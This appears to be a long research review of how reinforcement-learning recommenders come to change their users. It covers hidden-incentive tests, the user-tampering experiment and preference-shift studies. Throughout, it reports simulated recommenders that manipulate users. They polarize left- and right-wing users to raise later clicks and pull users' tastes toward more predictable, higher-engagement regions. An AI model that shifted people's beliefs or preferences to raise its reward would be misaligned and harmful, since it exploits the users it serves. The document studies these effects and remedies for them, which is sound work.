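This learner was a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0. It stored one value for each of the two actions and took the action with the higher value, except on 10% of steps, when it explored at random. Each value was the average of all rewards that had followed that action. In three of the first five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time.

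If the learner's previous action were equally likely to have been cooperating or defecting, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the learner would defect. But the learner usually repeats its previous action, so it overestimates the value of cooperating and underestimates the value of defecting.

The cooperation isn't stable, however. During a long run of cooperation, the occasional random defection usually gives a reward of 1/2, which raises the stored value of defecting until the learner switches. The first deliberate defection also gives 1/2, but each one after that gives −1/2, and the stored value of defecting soon falls back below that of cooperating. The learner then returns to cooperating, and the process repeats.

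The stored values confirm this account. In the cooperative runs, the values for cooperating and defecting were both close to −0.07. To produce those averages, about 93% of cooperative steps and 43% of defections must have followed a cooperative step. The learner would then have cooperated about 86% of the time, which agrees with the observed range.

To produce the failure, Krueger and colleagues had to give the learner an invented memory of a defection that earned −1/2 and start it off as if it had just cooperated. It then learned to cooperate in 10 of 30 runs, but it always learned to defect without these two steps. The cooperation continued when they extended the original runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps, although they note that they have not proved it would last forever.

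*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) clarifies what kind of failure this is. It studies value-based learners whose rewards depend on their policy as well as on the action they take. Recommendation is one of its examples, because people who know how recommenders work may avoid clicking on a cat video for fear of getting many more. One of its test problems has rewards of 0, 10, 5 and 15. Subtracting 10 from each and dividing by 10 gives the rewards in the table above, and for a learner with a fixed policy the two problems are the same. Bell and colleagues proved that if a learner's stored values become accurate and its exploration dies away, it can settle only on a policy whose every action is the best available given that policy. Here the only such policy is to always defect. The theorem doesn't apply directly to Krueger and colleagues'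 learner, which never stopped exploring, but that learner didn't settle on cooperation either and kept alternating between cooperating and defecting.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found a similar cycle between two separate Q-learners playing the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Each learner seldom tries the action it currently thinks is worse, so its estimate for that action goes out of date. The two learners tend to switch actions at nearly the same time, which keeps their estimates wrong. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that the effect disappears if a learner updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed. A detail of how a short-sighted learner updates its estimates can therefore affect whether it gives up immediate reward.

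### The news simulation

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty, which determines how often its users visit, and a level of interest in each type of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on an article. The loyalty of that user type then rises or falls in proportion to the type's interest in the top article. The user type's interest in that kind of article always rises slightly, and its interests in the other kinds shrink to compensate.

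The recommender was a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained to predict which type of article the user would click. Its only input was the user's type, and it sampled the top article from its predicted probabilities. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 learners, each with its own copy of the site, and repeated the experiment 20 times. The learners trained independently in one condition, while in the other the least accurate learners copied the weights of the most accurate ones every ten steps.

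Users changed in both conditions, because the simulation makes them change whatever the recommender does. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of visitors change faster, and made visitors' interests change faster and by more overall. Within a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

Faster change could be a by-product of better prediction, since a recommender that shows people what they like also increases their loyalty and strengthens their interests. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared learners under selection with independent learners at equal accuracy. The learners under selection changed their users less than the independent learners did when accuracy was below 60%, and more only when it was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues concluded that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive. The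 comparison doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because an audience of one type is easier to predict, so high accuracy is partly a result of the change. The unit tests are better evidence that selection itself matters, since cooperating in those tests lowers the immediate reward.

The network had slightly more information about its users than the learners in the unit tests had. It received each user's type, but this fixed label does not show how interested users of that type currently are in each topic or how loyal they have become. By training on clicks, the network learned to estimate each type's interests, so its weights roughly represented one part of the user state. Predicting the next click does not require estimating loyalty, because the user has already arrived. It also does not require estimating how the recommendation will change that user.

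### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy called context swapping, in which each learner moves to a different copy of the environment at every step, following a fixed rotation. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to the same copy before the next round. A learner that cooperates then gives up 1/2, and the benefit goes to the next learner to arrive, which is a competitor in the ranking.

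In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the failures to nearly the level of learners without selection. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, in which up to 20% of actions were still cooperative. Context swapping also ended the Q-learning failures, because each learner now faced another learner's previous action, which was no longer correlated with its own.

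Context swapping failed in the news simulation. Combined with selection, it had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. The simulation had 20 learners and an interval of ten steps, so the number of learners was not the problem. Krueger and colleagues attribute the failure to the copies of the site growing apart as their users change, so that the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong for another. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, every copy follows the same rules and differs only in one previous action. A real platform would also have to find groups of users that resemble but don't influence each other.

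### Where the information about change resides

A cooperative learner in the second unit test behaves as if it could predict that cooperating now will increase its reward later, but it has nowhere to represent this prediction. Training leaves behind only the value of $\theta$. The learner has no input and no memory, so its internal numbers are the same at every step, and a probe could not find anything in them that tracks the hidden state.

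An outsider couldn't work out how the environment works from that value either. Krueger and colleagues also ran versions of the test in which cooperating brings more reward immediately. Even a myopic learner should cooperate in those versions, so an outsider who found a cooperative value of $\theta$ could not tell which of the two environments had produced it. By contrast, an outsider who knew the click rates and the discount factor could recover the hooking probability from the four stored values for the two-state user.

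The information about how actions change the environment enters during selection. Each learner's habits affect its environment and therefore its score, and the weights of the highest-scoring learners are copied. The learner itself doesn't have to store a description of these effects. It would therefore fail a revaluation test. If past cooperation suddenly stopped increasing reward, $\theta$ would stay the same until further training changed it.

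Population-based training copies settings as well as weights, so the copied learning rate might also matter. A low learning rate would help a cooperative learner stay cooperative, because gradient descent would push it towards defection more slowly. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) reports a test that separates the two, in which the researchers trained a new network from scratch using the best schedule of settings a population had found. The results were similar in image classification but worse and less stable in reinforcement learning, where the researchers suggest it may be better to regard such methods as training the weights. The news simulation is less ambiguous, because Krueger and colleagues switched off the random changes to settings, so selection could act only on differences in the weights.

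### Whether the results extend to large networks

These learners are far simpler than any recommender in use, and Krueger and colleagues call the news simulation extremely crude. They also chose the rule for how its simulated users change. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often real recommenders exploit such incentives or how strongly they affect people.

The simplicity is an advantage for testing the narrower claim that a learner can exploit a change in its environment without representing it. A policy with a single parameter is too small to contain a model of the user. If a large network had shifted its users, researchers would have to search millions of weights for such a model, and failing to find one would be weak evidence that none existed.

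*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) extends selection among learners beyond toy problems to language models. In a run on Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, the highest-scoring model at the end came from a line of copies that had moved repeatedly between very different training settings. Puzzles don't become easier because a model has answered them, so this run did not create the kind of incentive Krueger and colleagues studied. The same procedure would create one if the score came from people whose later responses depended on the model's earlier answers.

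Companies might also select among learners without using population-based training. *non myopia stories*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that engineers who try several training set-ups and keep the best one are running a slow selection process. If they judge recommenders by how many users are still active after some months, they could favour one that changes its users, even if every version trained only on immediate clicks. The essay calls this selection fairly weak and leaves open whether it is strong enough to have an effect. Choosing the best of eight versions gives at most three bits of information, whereas population-based training makes new choices throughout training.

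A large network could also differ from these learners because it has room for a model. In the comments on the essay, one reader argued that selection would produce systems that repeat whatever scored well in the past. Another replied that systems able to plan would replace these, because planners adapt faster when conditions change. The first reader doubted that planning would help outside simple settings, because a planner's estimates of value may be too unreliable in complex ones. Krueger and colleagues' unit tests cannot resolve this disagreement, because none of their learners could plan.

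## A table of values that learns to polarize: the user tampering experiment

Evans and Kasirzadeh's *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) gave its learner a running record of what each user had seen and clicked, whereas the learners in Krueger and colleagues' unit tests had nothing to observe. This Q-learner chose political articles for simulated users and kept its action values in a table, as in the two-state example but with millions of entries. It learned to show left-wing users right-wing articles, which in this simulation makes them click left-wing articles more often, and then to switch to left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The paper, published in revised form in 2023, calls this behaviour user tampering.

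### Why a recommender has a reason to change its users

Evans and Kasirzadeh began with a causal influence diagram, a map of a decision problem with nodes for the system's decisions, the rewards it tries to maximise and other relevant variables. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into a decision marks information available for that decision.

Their first diagram contained only recommendations, rewards and the recorded state of the user, and they used a thought experiment to show that it was incomplete. Two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for them, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another variable, $\theta$, for the user's preferences,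 opinions and interests. Each recommendation can change $\theta$, which affects what the user clicks later and therefore the reward.

This chain creates what Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call an instrumental control incentive. Let $U$ be the total reward, $o$ what the system observes, and $X$ some variable such as the user's interests. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the reward if $X$ alone took the value that another decision $d$ would have given it, while the system still made its original decision. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some $d$ makes a difference:

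$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid o\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid o\,]$$

Suppose a user clicks left-wing articles 40% of the time and right-wing articles 10% of the time, and that seeing a right-wing article raises their left-wing click rate to 42.2%. With ten recommendations left, the best plan is to show only left-wing articles, for 4.0 expected clicks. If the user saw a left-wing article first but their interests changed as if it had been right-wing, the expected total would be 0.4 + 9 × 0.422 = 4.2. The totals differ, so the incentive exists. The best plan never uses it, because actually showing the right-wing article would lose 0.3 expected clicks immediately and gain only 0.2 later.

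Evans and Kasirzadeh therefore use another term, "instrumental goal", for cases where influencing the variable also increases the system's accumulated reward. With thirty recommendations left, recommending the right-wing article still loses 0.3 clicks but gains 0.64 later, so changing the user increases the total reward.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. An analyst can check this without knowing any of the numbers. But the diagram can't show how strong an incentive is, as they acknowledge, and it leaves out how the system works inside. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) describes incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict an agent's behaviour "without knowing its implementation details",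 assuming the agent is smart enough to do what helps it.

Everitt and colleagues also suggested removing the incentive by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts the original, uninfluenced user would make. Evans and Kasirzadeh agree that this would work in principle, but object that nobody knows how to build a good enough model of a person's preferences, or how to let it follow changes the person would have gone through anyway. The remedy would also add an explicit user model to a system that may have had none.

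### Two definitions of user tampering

Under the first definition, user tampering is "learnable" for a recommender that has an instrumental goal to affect the user's interests at some time step. This is close to what Krueger and colleagues call a present incentive, and a particular learner might never act on it.

The second definition concerns behaviour. Let $\pi$ be the policy the recommender learned, and $\pi'$ the policy the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' interests. The recommender "exploits" user tampering if $\pi$ and $\pi'$ recommend different things in at least one state.

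By this definition, the far-sighted learner in the two-state example exploits user tampering. It shows B to neutral users, but would show them A if B never hooked anybody. The definition depends only on what the two policies recommend, so a policy can meet it whether it stores four numbers or simulates the user's reactions in detail.

Taken literally, the definition is also too easy to meet. Q-learning explores at random, so two training runs in the same world can disagree somewhere in a large table. In practice, Evans and Kasirzadeh judged exploitation from the sequence of recommendations. That is reasonable here, because a recommender that could not change its users would gain little if it kept showing right-wing articles to someone who had already shown a clear preference for left-wing ones.

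Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, separate incentive from intent. They say a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They point out that some formal tests for intent require the system's world model, which is hard to access in a model-free learner. One alternative they discuss is to change how the system's actions affect people. If the system then adapts in a way that preserves its influence, they suggest, the behaviour would seem to come from planning.

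Adaptation is evidence of planning only when it happens without retraining, as in the revaluation test, so the suggestion needs that condition. The second definition of user tampering also compares behaviour in two worlds, but it allows a full training run in each, and a table retrained in a new world will adapt without any planning.

### Thirty articles and five users

In the simulation, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user and then starts again with another. Each time it picks an article from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and it earns a reward of 1 for a click. The discount factor is 0.999, so a click at the end counts for almost as much as one at the beginning. Five types of user are equally common in training, and they start with these chances of clicking:

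| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

These numbers change only when a left-wing or right-wing user sees an article from the opposing side. The user's chance of clicking articles from their own side is then multiplied by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, which averages 1.055. Evans and Kasirzadeh capped the chances at 0.75 because they thought it would be unrealistic for users to click on everything from their own side. Centrist users never change, and no user's chance of clicking ever falls.

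They based the rule, which they describe as highly simplified, on research by Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization. The simulation can show whether a learner will exploit such an effect, but the rule is too simple to show how strong the effect is in people.

If a user had already been identified as strongly left-wing, the recommender would get more clicks by polarizing them. Showing the user thirty left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks on average, while showing eleven right-wing articles and then nineteen left-wing ones would bring about 14.8.

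### Profile, polarize, satisfy

Evans and Kasirzadeh ran the trained policy 10,000 times with each type of user and plotted how often it chose each source at each step. With left-wing users, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the steps, which revealed the user's leaning. It then showed mainly right-wing articles, although the user seldom clicked them. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing articles, which the user was now more likely to click. With right-wing users it learned the reverse, while centrists got recommendations that matched their initial preferences.

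The first phase also does harm. All the counts start at zero, so the policy cannot yet tell users apart, and any left-wing article it shows to distinguish them also polarizes the right-wing users who see it.

Evans and Kasirzadeh compared the policy with a simple baseline that recommends at random for the first ten steps and then always uses the source with the highest click rate so far. The baseline earned about as much reward. A rough calculation for a strong-left user suggests why. If the learned policy makes seven profiling recommendations, split between left-wing and centrist articles, then recommends eight right-wing articles and fifteen left-wing ones, it gets about 11.8 clicks. The baseline gets about 11.7 if it correctly settles on the left-wing source. It has no deliberate polarizing phase, but about a third of its random recommendations are right-wing, and these raise the user's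 chance of clicking left-wing articles from 0.40 to about 0.48.

Deliberate polarizing therefore increases clicks only slightly. If the learned policy had profiled the user the same way and then shown only left-wing articles, it would have received about 11 clicks, or 0.8 fewer. Evans and Kasirzadeh were worried that the learner arrived at the polarizing policy every time they retrained it, even though policies without deliberate polarizing did about as well. A company in the same position would lose little by using the baseline, at least if its users changed as these do.

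### The counts that do the profiling

The designers built information about what kind of person the user is into the learner's input, although "profiling" suggests that the learner works this out itself. The input is a state made up of six counts, which are the numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles the user has seen so far and the number of each that they clicked. The simulation updates the counts after every recommendation, and the learner looks up the matching row in its table.

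To count the rows, split each source's total into articles clicked and articles skipped. This gives six whole numbers that add up to at most 30, and there are

$$\binom{36}{6} = 1{,}947{,}792$$

ways to choose them. With one value for each source, the full table has about 5.8 million entries.

One row of the table covers users who have clicked two of four left-wing articles and none of four centrist ones. Someone who knew the five user types could use Bayes' rule to calculate that such a user is strong-left with a probability of 60% and moderate-left with a probability of 22%. The learner never does this calculation. About 82% of the training users who reached that row were left-wing, and the row's three values reflect the rewards that followed for all the users who reached it. The values therefore weight the user types in the same proportions that Bayes' rule gives, because those were the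 proportions among the training users who reached the row.

Evans and Kasirzadeh note that the recorded behaviour is an implicit estimate of the user's interests. They also argue that any recommender trained by reinforcement learning needs some such record to connect its recommendations with their later effects, and give the example of counting a user's clicks in each category over the last hour, six hours and day. An engineered state can thus represent much about the user before any learning happens. A probe for the user's political leaning would succeed on the six counts themselves, so by the standard of Li and colleagues its success would not show that the learner had learned to represent anything.

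The same fact explains why the three phases appeared again when Evans and Kasirzadeh tried the trained policy on four new types of user, including an extremely left-wing user and a left-wing user with little interest in centrist articles. A table cannot generalise from one row to another, but the new users' clicks produce counts that the original users could also have produced, so the learner can look up rows that it filled during training.

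A recommender needs even less information to polarize users. Averaged over the five types, the initial chance of a click is 0.22 for every source. If users never changed, a recommender that could not see clicks and knew only how many articles it had shown would average 6.6 clicks over 30 articles, whatever sources it chose. Under the polarization rule, it could get about 8.8 by showing everyone twelve right-wing articles and then eighteen left-wing ones. This would polarize the left-wing users, even though the recommender could not tell who they were. The six counts help the policy decide which way to push each user, but in this simulation a learner could discover without them that pushing users increases clicks.

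### What the counts leave out

The counts contain more information about the hidden user than their click rates suggest. For a left-wing user, the number of right-wing articles shown equals the number of times the simulation has polarized them. After ten such articles, a strong-left user's chance of clicking a left-wing article averages about 0.68. If the simulation draws a new random factor each time, as the rule is written, the actual chance is usually within about 0.05 of that average. So if the user's type is known, this count in the learner's input nearly determines how far the user has been polarized.

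The counts omit the order of events, which sometimes matters. Suppose a left-wing user has seen ten left-wing articles and clicked six of them, and has seen ten right-wing articles. If the left-wing articles came first, a strong-left user is three times as likely as a moderate-left one to have clicked six. If the right-wing articles came first, both types are equally likely to have clicked six, because both would have become more partisan by then. The learner uses the same row of the table in either case. Omitting the order probably matters little, since the trained policy tends to show the articles in the same order.

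Evans and Kasirzadeh chose a table over a neural network partly because tabular Q-learning provably converges on the best policy, whereas a network might settle on a safe policy even when tampering would earn more. The proof assumes that the recorded state and the chosen action fix the probabilities of what happens next. The story of Alice and Bob shows that this is false for click records, and it is also false for the six counts. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the learned policy was the best possible one, though their result still stands as an observation of what the learner did over several training runs.

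### Does the system recognise that it cannot influence centrists?

Evans and Kasirzadeh write that with centrist users the recommender "recognizes its actions hold no discernible causal influence". They base this on how often the policy chose each source, which was in line with the centrists' own preferences.

A lookup table has no place to store such a fact. In the rows that centrists typically reach, showing a centrist article has the highest value, so the policy shows one. This reveals little about influence. Suppose that in a second simulation, each right-wing article raised a centrist's chance of clicking left-wing articles by 1%. Even after 29 right-wing articles, that chance would have risen only from 0.20 to 0.27, still well below the 0.40 for centrist articles, so influencing the user would never gain the recommender clicks. For a user who was certainly a centrist, the stored values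 under the best policy would be identical in the two simulations, even though the recommender can influence the user in only one of them.

The learner learned a set of numbers that make it behave differently towards people with different click records. Like the table for the two-state user, these numbers include no separate estimate of how an article changes a user, so the learner would fail the revaluation test too.

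### Other rules for how opinions change

The polarizing phase depends on the rule that opposing articles push people further towards their own side. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a simulation of 100 people over 30 time steps with nearly the opposite rule. In that simulation, people become polarized when the system keeps showing them content that matches their current opinion. Occasionally showing them different content weakens the effect but reduces engagement somewhat.

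Under that rule, a recommender can polarize its users without giving up any clicks, so even a myopic one would do it. Yet even if it polarized every user, it might not count as exploiting user tampering under the second definition. If users' opinions were fixed, the best policy would again be to show them what they already agree with, so the recommender could learn the same policy whether or not opinions can change.

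Evidence from people is also mixed. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, contrasts the findings of Bail and colleagues with a field experiment by Levy. In Levy's experiment, people who followed news outlets from the other side on Facebook came to dislike that side less. Sparr suggests that the two results may not conflict, because Bail and colleagues measured differences in political opinion, while Levy measured hostility.

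### Deep networks

Evans and Kasirzadeh called for repeating the experiment with deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network and is closer to what companies use. No direct replication seems to have appeared. Some later work trains deep networks to steer opinions but rewards them for it. In *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024), for example, the reward depends on how close users' opinions are to a chosen target. This shows that such steering is possible in a simulation, but not that it emerges from training on clicks.

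Sparr's master's thesis comes closest. In its simulation, a user's political belief is a number between −1 and 1, and articles fall into seven categories from far left to far right. Articles near the user's belief pull it towards them, while distant ones push it away. Users who get poor recommendations may leave, and those who stay see up to 500 articles. Sparr trained one deep Q-network with an ordinary reward of 1 for each click and −1 if the user left. A second network earned a reward only for clicks on the most extreme articles, and a third only for clicks on moderate ones.

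| Recommender | Click rate | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.17 | 100% |
| Simple baseline | 0.61 | 20% |
| Network rewarded for all clicks | 0.60 | 15% |
| Network rewarded for clicks on extreme articles | 0.59 | 18% |
| Network rewarded for clicks on moderate articles | 0.51 | 23% |

The network rewarded for all clicks first sampled the user's tastes and then catered to them, much as the baseline did. It generally avoided far-left and far-right articles, even for users with extreme beliefs. Left-wing and right-wing users ended up somewhat further apart on average, but fewer held extreme views. The other two networks moved users strongly towards the content that earned the networks reward.

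This result doesn't contradict Evans and Kasirzadeh's, because Sparr's simulation lacks the incentive to polarize users that theirs has. In Sparr's simulation, the chance of a click depends on the distance between the article and the user's belief, so an extreme user shown extreme articles clicks about as often as a moderate user shown moderate ones. Polarizing a user therefore reduces clicks during the shift and doesn't increase them afterwards. A fair test of whether deep networks learn to tamper would need users who click more once they have changed.

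Instead of the six counts, the networks in Sparr's thesis received the last 100 recommendations in order, each with its category and whether the user clicked, for a total of 800 numbers. To estimate a user's belief, a network would have had to combine these entries itself, and it could have used their order, which the counts don't record. Sparr tracked clicks, departures and changes in belief but did not examine the networks' hidden activations, so it is unknown whether they formed such an estimate or found a cruder rule that worked as well.

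## A recurrent recommender that was handed a user model: the preference-shift experiment

Unlike Sparr's networks, the recommender that Carroll and colleagues trained in the same year had a recurrent memory. It learned to move simulated users far from their original tastes. Its input already contained estimates of each user's preferences, which a separate calculation had produced, so it is a weaker place to look for a learned user model than its memory and behavior suggest.

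### Users whose tastes lie on a circle

In the simulation, a user's preference is a direction on a circle, and so is every item. The engagement an item brings is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. At each step the recommender picks one of six slates, each a mixture of items spread around one direction. The user always chooses something, and the probability of choosing item $x$ is

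$$P(x \mid s, u) \propto P(s = x)\, e^{\beta\, x \cdot u}$$

Here $P(s=x)$ is the item's share of the slate, and $\beta$ sets how closely choices follow the preference $u$. $\beta$ varies around the circle, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. If a slate covered the circle evenly, a user at 80° would average about 0.45 engagement per choice, and a user at 270° about 0.86. Content is equally plentiful in every direction, so the recommender gains from moving users to 270° only because they choose less randomly there.

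Users start near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. They expect future slates to resemble the most common items in the current one, and their preferences drift towards whatever would suit those items. The value a user assigns to a possible next preference $u'$ is

$$V(u') = \mathbb{E}\big[\,0.9\; x \cdot u_t + 0.1\; x \cdot u'\,\big]$$

where $x$ is the item the user expects to choose next. Preferences with higher values are more likely to come next. A recommender can therefore pull users round the circle by repeatedly showing content from one side.

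Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic model in which people choose their own preferences. They acknowledge that they also picked a setting in which a far-sighted recommender would act on its incentive. The experiment can't show how common such settings are.

### What a longer horizon changed

The recommender was a recurrent network with 64 memory cells. Carroll and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, using a discount factor of 0.99. They trained a myopic version the same way, but with a discount factor of 0. In the first experiments, both versions learned by interacting directly with the simulated users.

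The long-horizon recommender concentrated users around 270°. The myopic one moved them in the same direction, but much less, so a shift towards 270° is not by itself evidence that a recommender takes later rewards into account. Under a recommender that showed random content, users drifted the other way, towards 80°.

To judge whether a shift was unwanted, Carroll and colleagues compared it with "safe shifts", which are changes that designers are willing to trust. Their two safe shifts were no change from the initial preferences and the change that would have happened under random recommendations, which they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, the second would be the change in a person who could see all available content and fully control how their tastes developed. Random recommendations are a rough substitute because they at least remove the recommender's influence over what the person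 sees.

The distance between an actual shift and a safe one depends on how the user would have liked the same items with the safe preferences:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\,x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\,\big]$$

Suppose a user's preference has moved from 130° to 270°, and the user chooses an item at 270°. The item scores 1 under the current preference and −0.77 under the original one, so this step adds 1.77 to the distance from the initial preferences.

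In the penalized versions, training subtracts these distances from engagement. With a weight of one third on each, the result is

$$r - \tfrac13 (r - r_0) - \tfrac13 (r - r_{\text{nat}}) = \tfrac13\,(r + r_0 + r_{\text{nat}})$$

where $r$ is engagement by the user's present preferences, $r_0$ by their initial ones and $r_{\text{nat}}$ by their natural ones. The penalized recommender therefore maximizes the sum of the three scores, which Carroll and colleagues also used to compare policies:

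| Total score | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By present preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one. But judged by their initial preferences, its users would have gained nothing overall from the items they chose, and judged by their natural preferences, they would have lost. The penalty reversed this and kept users' preferences closer to where they began or would have drifted anyway. It also lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight.

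The sum of 16.05 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize that sum. The result shows that the training worked, but not whether the sum measures what is good for users. Carroll and colleagues present the sum only as a better proxy than engagement alone. They note that a system scored only on closeness to initial preferences would try to stop people from ever changing.

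*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) later generalized the underlying difficulty to decision problems in which the system's actions can change a person's reward function, so that different versions of the person score the same event differently. The sum above gives equal weight to three versions of each user.

### The estimates in the recommender's input

Carroll and colleagues report in an appendix on training settings that, at each step, the recommender received the current slate, the user's previous choice and three estimates from a hidden Markov model. Such a model represents a state that changes over time and can be observed only through its effects. The estimates were of the user's current preferences, the user's initial preferences, revised using all later choices, and the preferences the user would have had by that step under random recommendations.

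Carroll and colleagues say that they supplied these estimates to speed up training and that doing so does not change the optimal policy. They are right about the optimum. Each estimate is calculated from the history of slates and choices, using a choice formula and user dynamics that are the same for every user. If $h$ is the history and $b(h)$ the estimates, then for any policy that receives both, some policy that receives only $h$ can calculate $b(h)$ and make exactly the same recommendations. The estimates therefore can't raise the best achievable score. They can't lower it either, because a policy can ignore them.

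That argument compares all possible policies, however large or hard to learn. It doesn't show that a network with 64 memory cells, trained in under half an hour on a laptop, would have found the same policy from the history alone. To do so, the network would have had to learn something equivalent to the belief update, which the hidden Markov model computed instead.

It also made the network's memory mostly unnecessary. In this simulation, the user state consists of the user's preferences and their expectations about future slates. The expectations follow directly from the current slate, which the recommender could see, so its input already contained a belief over the whole user state. An unpenalized recommender would have needed memory only to keep track of how many steps remained.

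As with the six counts in the user tampering experiment, a probe could read the user's preferences from the input itself, so finding them in the activations would not show that the network had learned to represent them.

The estimates of present and initial preferences contain no prediction of how each of the six slates would change the user. The third estimate depends on the user dynamics, but only under random recommendations. The network's scores are compatible with its having learned to predict the effects of the slates, or only which slate to show for each estimate. The myopic recommender received the same estimates but shifted users far less, so the difference came from the discount factor and not from the estimates.

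Someone would have to retrain the network on slates and choices alone to find out what it would have encoded on its own. They could then test whether its activations revealed the user's preferences better than an equally simple function of its input. Carroll and colleagues did not need this test because they were studying how to predict and limit preference shifts.

### Simulator, observation and penalty

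A user model can enter this experiment in three places, and they have different consequences for what the finished recommender contains.

| Where the user model is | What it does | Needed after training? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Produces choices for the recommender to learn from | No |
| Observation | Gives the recommender estimates of the user's preferences | Yes |
| Penalty | Works out how far the recommender has moved the user from a safe shift | No |

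After training, a company could delete the simulator and the penalty but would have to keep the source of the observations, because the policy takes them as input at every step. The policy would still reflect how the simulator and the penalty had shaped its rewards.

The first experiments used the simulated users themselves instead of a learned simulator, and calculated the penalty exactly from the true user dynamics. Real companies can't do either, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a user model on 7,500 recorded histories of ten steps each. The histories contained slates and choices but no preferences. The model, a small transformer, estimated each user's next preference, and the choice formula converted that estimate into a predicted choice. Training adjusted the estimates until the predicted choices matched the recorded ones. The model can then simulate a new recommender's effect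 on a user by repeatedly predicting a choice and adding it to the history.

The penalty still worked when the recommenders trained entirely on this model's predictions. Tested on the true simulated users, the penalized recommender had a sum of 15.52, and the unpenalized one 3.36. But the learned model was least accurate about the unpenalized recommenders, which most needed checking. It estimated the sum for this unpenalized recommender at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. For the unpenalized recommender in the earlier table, it estimated a score by natural preferences of 2.05, when the true score was −1.09, so a designer relying on the model would have mistaken a loss for a moderate benefit. The model still ranked both penalized recommenders above both unpenalized ones.

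The remedy itself requires a detailed model of humans. It has to estimate what users wanted before the recommender reached them, and what they would want now if they had seen random content, which nobody can observe. The designers also have to supply a formula for how preferences lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues found that the estimates held up when this formula was moderately wrong, and that worse predictions of choices gave some warning of the error. They mention that a designer could avoid the formula by predicting and penalizing changes in behaviour instead, but would then lose the estimates of preference. A system that predicts behaviour still contains a model of humans, so anyone who wanted no such model in the training process could not use either version.

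Where a supplied user model comes from can also affect how to describe the recommender. *Discovering Agents* (2022) considers a recommender that receives a model of a user's initial opinion and maximizes the clicks the model predicts. By the paper's test, the recommender influences people in a goal-directed way if it would adapt its recommendations to a change in how people react to them. It passes if the user model was fitted to past clicks, as is common in practice, because a change in people's reactions would then change the model's predictions. The recommender's own network might be no more complicated than that of a recommender that fails the test.

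Other research keeps the user model out of the policy's input. In *Value Function Decomposition in Markov Recommendation Process* (2025), a network trained on real interaction data simulates the users. The researchers deliberately hide its user state and transitions from the recommenders, which receive only the record of recommendations and feedback. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), a learned model of engagement supplies rewards for training a recommender. When the researchers changed five-star ratings in a user's history to one star, the model's prediction for the same candidate item changed. This is evidence about the engagement model, but the recommender trained on its rewards may not have learned the same thing.

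### Policies that had to form their own estimates

*RecSim NG* (2021) is a framework for simulating recommenders and their users. One of its recommenders received the last 15 items a user had consumed and learned to compress them into a list of numbers, which the paper calls a belief state. The recommender was trained only to increase reward, so nothing required these numbers to describe the user in any recognisable way.

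*Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which the designers supply part of the user state but not the user dynamics. Its model-free recommender can observe a simulated worker's initial health and initial trust in the system, but not the worker's type or the parameters that govern how the worker's health changes.

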